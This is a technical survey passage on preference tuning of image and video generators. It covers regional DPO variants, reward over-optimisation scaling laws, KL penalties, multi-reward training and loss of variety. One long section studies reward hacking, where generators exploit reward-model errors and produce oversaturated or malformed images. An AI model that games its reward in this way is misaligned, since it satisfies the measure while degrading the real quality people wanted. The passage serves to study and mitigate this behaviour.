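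The results on video are more encouraging. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, the motion score, which was part of the reward, rose from 0.59 to 0.86 with DanceGRPO and to 1.15 with ViPO. The total score on VBench, a separate video benchmark, went from 80.9 to 80.8 with DanceGRPO and to 81.7 with ViPO. Ni and colleagues had to write their own version of DanceGRPO for this model.

*ToPO* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) derives its weights from a preference pair, so it can take into account how the two images differ. The frozen base model, which Diffusion-DPO already needs, denoises both images under the same noise at four noise levels. The method gives more weight to the places and noise levels where the model's errors on the two images differ most. Because two independent images differ almost everywhere, it also uses cross-attention to find which patches correspond to which words. If the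 prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, and the digits are legible in only one image, the patches linked to "42" gain weight. Differences in background texture, which the prompt doesn't mention, lose weight.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO raised the GenEval score to 50.9%, compared with 45.9% for the released Diffusion-DPO model. Two control runs help explain the gain. One weighted every location and noise level equally but kept ToPO's other additions. The other shuffled the uneven weights so that they fell in the wrong places.

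| Weights | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 47.1% | 21.24 | 0.77 |
| Shuffled | 49.3% | 21.38 | 0.74 |
| As ToPO assigns them | 50.9% | 21.54 | 0.81 |

Shuffled weights, although placed at random, produced more than half of the improvement over uniform weights on GenEval, but they did worse than uniform weights on ImageReward. Each row is a single run, so the safest reading is that correct placement helps, but by less than the full gap between ToPO and Diffusion-DPO suggests.

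ToPO also improved SDXL. In a blind study with 16 participants, people preferred its images to those of Diffusion-DPO in 63% of comparisons. The GenEval score for position was 12.8% for the untuned model, 10.8% after Diffusion-DPO and 16.8% after ToPO. ToPO's score was the highest of the methods compared, but the layout was still wrong about five times out of six.

### Prompts with several objects

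A common failure with the prompt "a red ball and a blue cube" is to draw both shapes but swap their colours. The fault covers two regions, each of which looks good by itself, and can be recognised only by comparing the image with the prompt.

In *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare captions as well as images. Their method, BiDPO, starts with an image and its caption. A vision-language model changes one detail of the caption, such as the colour of a ball, and an editing model changes the image to match. This gives two images and two captions, with each caption correct for one image and wrong for the other. BiDPO then trains the generator to denoise each image better with its own caption than with the other. A mask based on the objects' bounding boxes gives full weight to the objects that the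 edit changed and half weight to everything else.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of SDXL with and without each part. The figures are overall scores on GenEval and T2I-CompBench, another test of prompts with several objects.

| Training of SDXL | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 43.6 |
| Image comparisons only | 53.0 | 45.6 |
| Caption comparisons for one image of each pair | 4.7 | 13.5 |
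| Captions and images (BiDPO) | 60.7 | 53.1 |
| BiDPO with region weights | 62.1 | 54.4 |

Most of the gain came from comparing captions across both images, and region weights added between 1.3 and 1.4 points. Comparing captions for only one image gave very poor results. A likely reason is that the edited caption then appears only as a wrong answer, so the model can lower the loss by denoising badly when given that caption. The full method prevents this because every caption is also the right answer for one of the images.

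Region weights helped most with attributes on T2I-CompBench, where the scores for colour, shape and texture each rose by two to three points. They hardly affected the position score on GenEval, which was 11% for the untuned model, 16% with BiDPO and 17% when the weights were added. Liu and colleagues had turned the weights off for training examples about counting and spatial relations, because these "require a global focus".

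A related problem arises when a user supplies photographs of several subjects, such as a particular dog and a particular toy, and the generator mixes up their features. *FocusDPO* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) damages one subject in a good image, much as Li and colleagues damage hands, but changes the mask during training. At each noise level, the method compares patches of the noisy image with the photograph of the subject and removes the best-matching patches from the mask, so that the loss concentrates on the parts the model has yet to get right. When these parts cover less than a tenth of the subject's area, the method also gives weight to finely textured patches, which are harder to reproduce.

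The reason one image is better can depend on the noise level, as in the earlier example of the cat and the dog. FocusDPO changes the region with the noise level, whereas ToPO changes how much weight it gives each noise level.

### Segments of a video

Quality can vary within a video. Suppose people compare two five-second clips of a horse. In clip A, the horse gallops well for four seconds, then grows a fifth leg. In clip B, it moves stiffly for the first four seconds but has four legs throughout. If people prefer A, a single label for the whole clip trains the model towards the fifth leg as well as the gallop.

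Another problem with ordinary video pairs is that the two clips usually start from separate noise and show different movements. Wu, Kag and colleagues introduced DenseDPO in 2025 after observing that annotators tend to choose the clip with less motion, since it usually has fewer visible artifacts. Each choice may be reasonable, but thousands of them together reinforce video models' existing tendency towards static scenes.

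DenseDPO makes each pair from a real video. It adds noise to the video, but not enough to erase the movement, and has the generator denoise two copies. Both clips then follow the original motion and differ in local detail. Neither is stiller than the other, so the preference for less motion doesn't affect the choice. Because the clips also stay aligned in time, annotators can compare them one short segment at a time. In the example of the horse, they would prefer A for the first four seconds and B for the last.

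DenseDPO used a third as many labelled pairs as ordinary DPO, but produced much better motion and matched it on visual quality, prompt following and consistency over time. A general-purpose vision-language model could also label the short segments about as well as reward models trained for the purpose, and training on its labels worked nearly as well as training on human labels. One-second segments are presumably easier to judge than whole clips, where the labeller has to weigh the faults in one clip against those in the other.

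LocalDPO and GenLPO should avoid the preference for stillness in much the same way, because both clips in a pair come from one real video and move identically outside the patch. GenLPO also chooses where to train by the size of the error, but for each camera and short interval separately, it takes the 30% of usable cells with the largest geometric error. This spreads training over the whole clip, even when most of the faults fall in one part of it. The encoder's compression across time limits how short the intervals can be.

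### Errors in the masks

The programs that find regions make some systematic mistakes. GenLPO counts an object as faulty only if the detector first finds it in the real video, so a distant cyclist whom the detector misses there will never produce a training pair, however badly the generator draws cyclists. Liu and colleagues discarded images with too many objects because detection and segmentation performed poorly on them. Their training set therefore has the least data on crowded scenes, where generators most need help with multiple objects.

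The judges that rank outputs are another source of error. Gu and colleagues warn that unusual materials, subtle forces and hidden objects may mislead theirs. Running the judge twice with the outputs in different orders removes rankings that depend on the order, but not errors that occur both times, such as mistakes about buoyancy. Reward models also often miss artifacts, and a map that redistributes their score can't reveal the artifacts they missed. In the human screening by Li and colleagues, annotators rejected more than half of the automatically built pairs, which suggests how many bad pairs can remain without checks.

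A mask also limits only where the loss measures errors. The generator uses the same weights for the whole image, so an update meant to correct a hand can also change the sky. Gu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and it is one reason to keep the global loss.

### Faults that belong to no single region

If a prompt asks for a cup to the left of an umbrella and the generator draws it to the right, it is hard to say which region is wrong. Both objects are well drawn, but their relative position is wrong, and moving either or both could fix it. A mask that covers both objects and the space between them may cover most of the picture, in which case the local loss is nearly the same as the global one. This is presumably why Liu and colleagues turned region weights off for such prompts.

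GenLPO can identify where a misplaced car belongs because its input includes a box for the car. The mask covers both the box and the car's actual position, and the box is the correct one. A prompt such as "a cup left of an umbrella" allows thousands of correct layouts and specifies none of them. Position errors are local only when the user or a planning program has already fixed the positions. Even then, a local loss may do little to correct them, as GenLPO's two-centimetre result shows.

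Some physical faults are local. If a mug hovers above a table, a mask can cover the gap beneath it. But if a ball rolls past a strong magnet without changing course, every frame may look fine, and the fault is in the ball's whole path and its relation to the magnet elsewhere in the scene. Gu and colleagues handle such cases with a planning stage that determines how the object should behave before the generator starts. They found that regional preference training made an insertion look more natural but could not add an interaction missing from the plan.

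Labels on regions or segments can miss errors in a video's story. If a video is supposed to show someone opening an umbrella because it has started to rain, but the umbrella opens first, each segment may still be excellent and would be labelled as good. Only a judgement of the whole clip can catch the wrong order, and using that judgement means training on a single score again.

### Training length and compute

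None of these studies trains long enough to show where the gains from regional training stop. GenLPO provides the fullest record, with FVD after each of four rounds.

| Training steps | MagicDrive-V2 | UniMLVG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8 | 36.1 |
| 200 | 82.6 | 30.9 |
| 300 | 80.5 | 30.8 |
| 400 | 78.8 | 30.0 |
| 500 | 78.2 | 29.3 |

On MagicDrive-V2, the last hundred steps produced roughly a third as much improvement as the hundred before, so progress may have been levelling off. On UniMLVG, the last two rounds brought equal gains, each larger than the second round's. ToPO came close to its best scores after about 300 of its 500 updates. When Li and colleagues trained on their damaged pairs with the ordinary loss, anatomical errors fell more and more slowly between 1,000 and 3,000 steps, while overall image quality could get worse. These curves suggest that much of the benefit comes early,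 but they can't show whether a larger or more varied set of faults would restart the improvement.

None of these studies compares regional and global training at equal measured compute. Gu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues come closest with their masked losses. They each changed the loss but kept the data and other settings fixed, and a mask adds almost no computation because it reuses errors already calculated for the global loss. Their comparisons are therefore probably fair for the training step itself, but they leave out the resources needed to produce the regions.

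Regional methods can require much more computation. ToPO makes the same number of updates as Diffusion-DPO, but to compute its weights, the frozen model must process both images at four noise levels, which adds eight passes per pair. By a rough count, this at least doubles the computation per update. Before each round, GenLPO has to generate a new video for every training scene, then run a detector, a depth estimator and a motion estimator on those videos. A developer could instead use the same amount of computation to train the global version for longer or on more pairs, and it is unknown how much of the regional advantage would remain in that comparison.

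## Reward errors, reward hacking and loss of variety

Preference tuning relies on a reward or a set of choices that is wrong about some images, whether the feedback covers whole images or regions. These errors matter little early in training, because most changes that raise the score also improve the image. Later, the easiest way to raise the score is often to exploit the reward's errors. This is called reward hacking. Real quality then peaks and falls while the score keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

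### Where quality peaks

To find the peak, a researcher has to know the true quality at every stage of training, and asking people each time is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a language reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised language models against the small models and tracked the large model's score, the "gold" reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the results well:

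best-of-N: gold reward = d·(α − γ·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d·(α − γ·log d)

The constant α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and γ sets how soon the small model's errors cancel the gain. The gain from best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2γ) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and γ = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which means keeping the best of about 1,400 samples. It returns to zero at 25 nats, four times the divergence at the peak. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

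Simple random noise in the reward can't explain this fall. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any rise in the reward is then a real gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or the reward has other kinds of error. For instance, a reward model might give high scores to outputs unlike any it was trained on.

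Larger reward models and more comparisons raised peak quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the language model being tuned mattered less. Larger models gained less from tuning, but their quality peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K, the KL divergence that the developer allows. They found that it grows roughly in proportion to

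√min(log M, K)

Both limits arise because the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. A divergence budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K outputs, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M outputs. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain, so a developer should let the divergence grow only about as fast as log M. More data helps slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies log M by 1.5 and the achievable gain by only 1.22.

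To test the formula, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. The square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. In these tests, the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model against the reward.

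Neither study included image generators, so their constants don't carry over, and the formulas would need to be tested separately. But the same rise and fall does occur in images. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against their own reward model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* and tracked PickScore, which they kept out of training. Both scores rose at first, but later PickScore stalled or fell. PickScore is also a reward model, so it only approximates how people would have judged the images.

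### Four rewards and their distortions

The most detailed study of what goes wrong in images is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026). They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. They ran about 3,000 training steps with each of four reward settings: HPS, a model of human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS and Grounding DINO together.

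Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt match. The images became vivid and oversaturated, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the scores for objects and prompt match but lowered those for human preference, aesthetics and image quality. The generator drew plain scenes centred on the requested objects, which are easy to detect. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier, but the images were still oversaturated.

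All four settings produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented this, the researchers collected 202 image pairs, each with one clean image and one with a visible artifact. They then measured how often each reward model scored the clean image higher, counting a tie as half correct.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Artifact higher | Tie |
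|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

Similar accuracies in this table can reflect different faults. HPS never tied, but its accuracy of 0.53 on 202 pairs is indistinguishable from guessing. Aesthetic Score gave the damaged image the higher score more often than chance would explain, so training on it may encourage artifacts. Grounding DINO and ORM each gave both images the same score on more than 70% of pairs, but were usually right on the rest. Under GRPO, a tie neither encourages nor discourages the artifact, so training can drift towards malformed objects when they improve something the reward does measure.

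ArtifactReward, the researchers' own addition, is the probability that a general vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The model's weights stay fixed, and an automatic search improves the wording of the question using the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images. Its accuracy of 0.80 can be compared fairly with that of the other rewards only if the search did not use the images in the test pairs. Even at that accuracy, ArtifactReward scored the damaged image higher in nearly a fifth of pairs, and longer training could exploit those errors too.

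Adding ArtifactReward to each setting raised the realism scores GPT-4o gave the images on the WISE benchmark. The table gives these scores for the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

| Reward | 1B, reward alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, reward alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
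| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

On the smaller model, even the flawed rewards raised realism above the untuned level. On the larger model, which started out more realistic, HPS and Grounding DINO each lowered realism when used alone. This suggests that a reward with a given set of errors becomes less useful as generators improve, because they have fewer faults it can correct. ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. It lowered the aesthetic score in several settings, including both that used HPS, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. Like ArtifactReward, the benchmark's judge is a vision-language model, so the two may miss some of the same faults.

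### Unrequested people and anime

Reward hacking can change the content or style of images without making them malformed. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model, a diffusion model with a scoring head, on about 800,000 human comparisons. By step 780 of reinforcement learning, the generator sometimes added people that the prompt didn't mention, and it drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt left the style open. The researchers noticed that the reward model tended to score images with people higher. It could also score an attractive picture with a small prompt error above a plainer one that followed the prompt exactly.

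Repairs that work well against artifacts may do little about a reward's bias in favour of certain subjects or styles. For example, an artifact detector would find nothing wrong with a well-drawn person in an otherwise empty street. A rule that keeps images close to the base model's usual output would also allow it, because the base model can already produce such an image. The rule is more likely to prevent a bent racket, which a good base model rarely draws.

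### What a KL penalty achieves

A KL penalty is the standard remedy for reward hacking, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared runs with and without the penalty at similar rewards. The hacking looked much the same in both, with repeated styles and colours when the reward was a model of human preferences and missing backgrounds when it was GenEval. The penalty had mainly slowed training. Liu, Yang and colleagues also found that it delayed hacking, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that it acts like early stopping.

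The Flow-GRPO experiments gave a more favourable result, as a suitable penalty preserved image quality at the same high reward. That result is based on measurements of quality and variety, whereas Liang, Zhang and Yang describe what they saw in sample images. The results may also differ because of the strength of the penalty or the length of training. A penalty can help at a given reward if some ways of reaching that reward stay closer to the base model than others, but not much if they all exploit the same error.

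GARDO, a method from late 2025, penalises moving away from the base model only for samples whose reward seems uncertain. It also periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling towards an outdated starting point. This should hold back progress less than a uniform penalty would. But a reward can be wrong without seeming uncertain. If human comparisons are biased towards people, reward models trained on them may all share that bias, in which case the affected rewards won't look uncertain.

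### Staying near the base model's images

Artifacts also arise when developers train directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain this geometrically in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. Among all possible pixel arrangements, realistic images occupy something like a thin curved surface, called a manifold. Ideally, preference tuning moves the generator's output along this surface towards the preferred images. DPO for flow-matching models can also push the output off the surface, because the loss falls as the error on the rejected image grows but doesn't specify what the generator should draw instead.

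They tested the idea with points in three dimensions, where they could measure the distance to the surface exactly. DPO with a weak pull towards the starting model put 92% of points in the preferred region, but none of them on the surface. A much stronger pull kept 88% on the surface but brought only 43% into the preferred region. Their own method, ThermoDPO, achieved about 92% on both measures. In the notation used earlier for DPO, its practical version uses the loss

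loss = τ·log( 1 + exp((s(x_l) − s(x_w))/τ) + exp((1 − t)²·e_w/τ) )

where s is the improvement over the base model, x_w and x_l are the preferred and rejected images, e_w is the model's squared error on the preferred image, and τ is a temperature that changes with the noise level t. The first exponential is large when the model has not learned the preference. The second is large when it denoises the preferred image badly, and so discourages the model from separating a pair by getting worse at both. The factor (1 − t)² makes this second term strongest when little noise remains.

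The researchers then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on preference pairs for text rendering. The results below use the same guidance strength throughout.

| Training | Text rendering | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| DPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| DPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |

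DPO improved text rendering but lowered scores on GenEval and HPSv3. Adding a KL penalty prevented most of this decline, though Han and colleagues still saw worse image quality in the samples. ThermoDPO improved all three scores. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images scored higher than ThermoDPO on GenEval and HPSv3 but improved text rendering only about half as much. In a small human comparison on 30 prompts, people generally preferred the visual quality of ThermoDPO's images.

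The paper's subtitle calls manifold drift "a root cause of reward hacking", a stronger claim than the paper's theorem supports. The theorem proves that a sample leaves the surface if a small enough update moves it partly at right angles to the surface, but not that DPO always does this. Drift off the surface also can't explain the unrequested people and the anime style, since such images lie on it. The method works from fixed pairs, and the researchers have not extended it to reinforcement learning on fresh samples.

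### Several rewards at once

If rewards have different errors, an image that exploits the errors in one should score lower on the others. When Liang, Zhang and Yang trained on GenEval alone, the images contained the right objects but little background. Adding HPS restored richer scenes. Reward hacking started later and was less severe, but it could still dominate after long enough training, so they also recommend stopping training early.

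Combining rewards also slows progress on each of them. After 300 rounds of training, the method of Liang, Zhang and Yang scored 0.98 on GenEval when that was the only reward and 0.92 when they added HPS and CLIP. With GRPO, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.77. Combined training divided each round's prompts equally among the three rewards, so part of the drop may come from training on fewer GenEval prompts.

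Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that adding up rewards is the wrong way to combine them. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, yet a weighted sum pushes every image upwards without limit. Once an image has reached the best honest score for its prompt, only exploits can raise it further. Their method, PG-OT, therefore sets separate targets for each prompt:

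1. Generate 50 images for the prompt and score them with every reward model.
2. Keep the images that no other image beats. One image beats another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The images that remain form the Pareto frontier.
3. Train the generator to move the scores of its other images towards the frontier. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, decides which frontier scores each image should move towards.
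4. At intervals, have a vision-language model look for early signs of hacking. If it finds any, drop the reward responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.
5. Continue with the remaining rewards, using better images as new targets when the generator produces them.

The researchers started with four rewards. Two, HP and ICT, predicted human choices with about 88% accuracy on two datasets, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. The figure for ICT may be too high, because Ba helped develop both ICT and one of the datasets. The checks removed HPS and CLIP during training.

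Ten annotators then compared images from SD3.5-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, after tuning with PG-OT, with images from other versions on 300 prompts. They preferred the PG-OT images in 76% of comparisons with the untuned model, 80% with a model tuned on a weighted sum of all four rewards, and 61% with one tuned on HP alone. Because they preferred PG-OT more often over the weighted sum than over the untuned model, the results suggest that tuning on the weighted sum helped little, if at all. HP alone came closest to PG-OT and is one of the two most accurate rewards, so part of PG-OT's success may come from dropping weak rewards rather than from how it combines strong ones.

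An average score can hide damage from reward hacking, so Ba and colleagues also counted the images that beat the untuned model's on all four rewards. PG-OT achieved this for 17% of prompts, compared with 12% to 13% for the weighted sums. Although human ratings improved, PG-OT beat the untuned model on CLIP's measure of prompt match only 44% of the time.

### Larger reward models and fresh labels

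A more direct fix is to make the reward more accurate. In 2025, RewardDance scaled vision-language reward models up to 26 billion parameters. With larger models, rewards stayed more varied across images during reinforcement learning, which the developers interpreted as resistance to hacking. Varied rewards suggest that the generator has not settled on one exploit, but whether people prefer the images has to be tested separately.

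Larger reward models are not more accurate in every design. When Liu, Yang and colleagues built their reward model on diffusion models of different sizes, average accuracy across four sets of human choices was 71% with 2 billion parameters and 70% with either 7 billion or 12 billion. They had not searched for the best layers to use in the larger models, so these results may understate how accurate those models can be. They suspect that the preference data limited accuracy more than model size did. HPSv3, the best of the reward models they compared, reached only 75%, though some of the remaining disagreement reflects differences in taste that no reward model could predict.

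If data is the limit, the choice of images to compare matters. The formula of Aouad and colleagues predicts small returns from more comparisons, but it assumes that someone chose the pairs without knowing how good the outputs were. Fresh labels on the current generator's images can do better, because they concentrate on the reward errors it has started to exploit. If half of its street scenes now contain an unrequested person, a few hundred comparisons of such scenes would expose the problem. Comparisons collected months earlier from another generator might contain almost no examples of it.

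The experiments described earlier give only weak support for this. The human labels that reduced distortion in Zhu and colleagues' videos came from a fixed collection, and the only evidence from McAllister and colleagues' test of live choices is a few sample images. Fresh labels also have limits, because annotators miss faults and disagree about taste, and each new round of training may create another exploit that they have to find.

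### A higher peak or a later one

Each of these repairs could raise the best quality that training can reach, or only let training run longer before quality falls. The two effects are easy to confuse because hacking starts later in both cases, but Gao and colleagues' curves show the difference. A KL penalty did not change the relation between true quality and divergence, so it made training safer without improving the best result. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak quality.

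Ba and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for a higher peak in image quality, because people judged the results and the comparison included each baseline's best checkpoint. Hong and colleagues also found higher realism with ArtifactReward than without it in every setting, though an AI judge gave the scores. Both teams added information that the original reward lacked, either by detecting artifacts or by removing inaccurate rewards.

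Repairs arguably only postpone reward hacking, because every reward model has errors and longer training will find the ones that remain. The observations by Liang, Zhang and Yang support this, since even several rewards together eventually failed. But a developer can stop training before that happens, so a repair is still useful if it improves the images at the best stopping point. To find that point, the developer needs a measure of quality that training has not exploited. Most of these image studies use other automatic scores, which may share the reward's errors.

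Stopping training early can also prevent a model from learning rare skills. Placing a cup to the left of an umbrella, for example, may take thousands of training steps to learn, while the background or style may start to deteriorate after a few hundred. A reward that is harder to exploit gives the model more time to learn such skills.

### Many seeds, one composition

A user who requests four pictures of a lighthouse usually expects four different pictures. Each one starts from different noise, determined by a number called the seed. After heavy tuning, all four may show the same white tower on the left at sunset, because the network now turns almost any noise into the same layout during the first few steps.

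A reward that scores images one at a time does not penalize a loss of variety across images. Suppose the base model draws the tower on the left in half its images and on the right in the other half, and the reward is 0.1 higher for the left. The formula for the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of the left position by exp(0.1/β). With β = 0.1, 73% of images show the tower on the left. With β = 0.01, fewer than one in 20,000 show it on the right. People may hardly care about a gap of 0.1, and it may only be an error in the reward, but when the penalty is weak (small β), it is enough to put the tower on the left in almost every image.

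Collapse can happen even if the two layouts have equal rewards. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of them has the same expected reward, so nothing restores the balance when random fluctuations in training disturb it. Once one layout becomes rare, few samples remain that could make it common again.

Researchers usually measure variety by generating several images per prompt from different seeds. A vision network such as DINOv2 turns each image into a list of numbers, and the measure is the average distance between these lists over all pairs of images. If three of four images are identical and the fourth is at a distance of 0.4 from them, three of the six pairs have a distance of 0.4 and the other three have a distance of zero, so the average is 0.2. Researchers can also sort the images into clusters and count the clusters. The result depends on the network, since a network that responds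 mainly to subject matter won't detect a loss of variety in lighting.

The losses in variety are large by such measures. In Passaro and colleagues' comparison, the models tuned on GenEval kept 36% to 72% of the original variety. Zhang and Liu also found a drop.

D2-Align, introduced in late 2025, treats this loss of variety as a form of reward hacking called preference mode collapse. Typical signs are a single style across many prompts and widespread overexposure. The method keeps the reward model frozen and learns a direction in the reward model's internal representation that corresponds to its bias. During training, it corrects the reward along this direction, so an image gains little just by matching the style that the bias rewards. This can preserve variety that a consistent bias would otherwise remove. The method is less suited to layouts that differ from prompt to prompt, because no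 single direction describes them.

DiverseGRPO, from the same period, changes the training rather than the reward model. It sorts the images generated for one prompt into clusters and gives a larger bonus to those in smaller clusters. If six of eight lighthouse pictures show the tower on the left and two show it on the right, the two get the larger bonus. It also applies a stronger penalty in the early denoising steps, where the generator decides the layout. DiverseGRPO reports 13% to 18% more variety in content than comparison methods at the same quality. A gain of that size would not fully restore a model that had lost half its variety.

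A bonus for rarity can also reward mistakes, such as a lighthouse with two lanterns, because they are rare too. GARDO avoids some of this by giving its diversity bonus only to images that already score well. This works as long as the reward gives flawed images low scores, but the 202 pairs showed that it often fails to do so when the flaws are artifacts.

### Variety that was error

Tuning is meant to remove some variety. Before tuning, pictures of "a cup left of an umbrella" differ partly because many have the cup on the right or leave out an object. Suppose half the pictures are correct, and the average distance is 0.2 between two correct pictures, 0.2 between two wrong ones, and 0.5 between a correct and a wrong one. The average distance over random pairs is then 0.35.

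| Model | Average distance, all images | Average distance, correct images |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, half correct | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| After tuning A, all correct | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After tuning B, all correct | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this example, tuning A lowers the usual measure of variety by 43% without losing any useful variety. Tuning B lowers the measure by 71% and makes the correct images more alike. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to measure variety among correct images only, before and after tuning.

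Passaro and colleagues' results allow a partial version of this check. Their tuned models all scored about 0.95 on GenEval, which means nearly every image had the right objects in the right places. Yet the model with a diversity bonus kept twice as much variety as DiffusionNFT. Removing wrong layouts can't explain this difference, because both models did so equally well. The prompts probably allowed most of the extra variety, but some of it may consist of malformed objects, which GenEval overlooks.

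The prompt is a fairly good guide to which variety a generator should keep. If the prompt specifies a red cup, a blue one is an error. If it doesn't mention colour, a generator that draws only white cups discards options that some users would have chosen. Quality is an exception, because nobody wants cups with cracked handles, even though few prompts rule them out.

Users also differ in how much variety they want, so a reward averaged over many people can't satisfy all of them. Someone looking for ideas benefits from four different lighthouses, while someone illustrating a book may need the same lighthouse on every page.

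## How much of the gain the base model already contained

When tuning makes a generator's images more alike, it may only be favouring images that the base model already produced occasionally. A user could then get the same result without training by generating several images from the base model and keeping the best one. But if tuning solves prompts that the base model almost never solves, generating more images is not a practical substitute. Three studies from November 2026 measured the extent of each effect in image generators, and together they found both.

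### Counting successes in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images for a prompt is correct. Drawing k images once would give a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number, n, count the m correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k images would contain a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The base model failed 32 times in a row on "a cup left of an umbrella", but when Zhang and Liu drew 128 images, four were correct. With n = 128 and m = 4, pass@1 is 3%, pass@8 is 23% and pass@32 is 69%, so the 32 failures were somewhat unlucky.

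Comparing pass@k before and after tuning shows whether the base model limits what tuning can achieve. Sharpening means that tuning makes the model produce more often what it already produced sometimes. If that is all tuning does, one image from the tuned model should succeed about as often as the best of a modest number from the base model, and pass@k should hardly rise at large k, because prompts that the base model never solves stay unsolved. Unlocking means that the tuned model solves prompts that the base model did not solve within the number of samples drawn.

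Zhang and Liu call a skill sharpened if 32 or fewer base images match one tuned image and pass@32 rises by at most 0.02. They call it unlocked if 32 base images are not enough, and mixed otherwise. These labels depend on the number of samples. At 95% confidence, a prompt with no success in 32 images could still have a success rate of up to about 9%. With no success in 128 images, the rate could still be up to 2.3%.

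### Results for six skills

Zhang and Liu compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the public Flow-GRPO version, which was trained on GenEval's checks. They used the 553 GenEval prompts, none of which appears in the training set, and gave both models the same 32 seeds for each prompt. An image counted as correct only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval's official rule often allows extra objects, so their scores are lower than the published ones.

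| Skill | Base, one image | Base, pass@32 | Tuned, one image | Tuned, pass@32 | Base images needed to match one tuned image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | more than 128 |
| Attribute binding | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |
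| All prompts | 51% | 92% | 91% | 99% | 31 |

Tuning sharpened the first four skills. The base model had already solved 347 of their 353 prompts within 32 images, which left only six for tuning to unlock. These results show how many images the base model would need to generate to match the gain from tuning, but not how much tuning could have helped on harder prompts.

Five of the six skills need 4 to 10 base images to match one tuned image, and position needs more than 128, so the overall figure of 31 doesn't describe any of them. On position prompts, 128 base images have an 89% chance of including a correct one, compared with 94% for a single tuned image. If the detector that supplied the reward chose the best of eight base images, it would recover 90% of the gain on the other five skills but only 41% on position.

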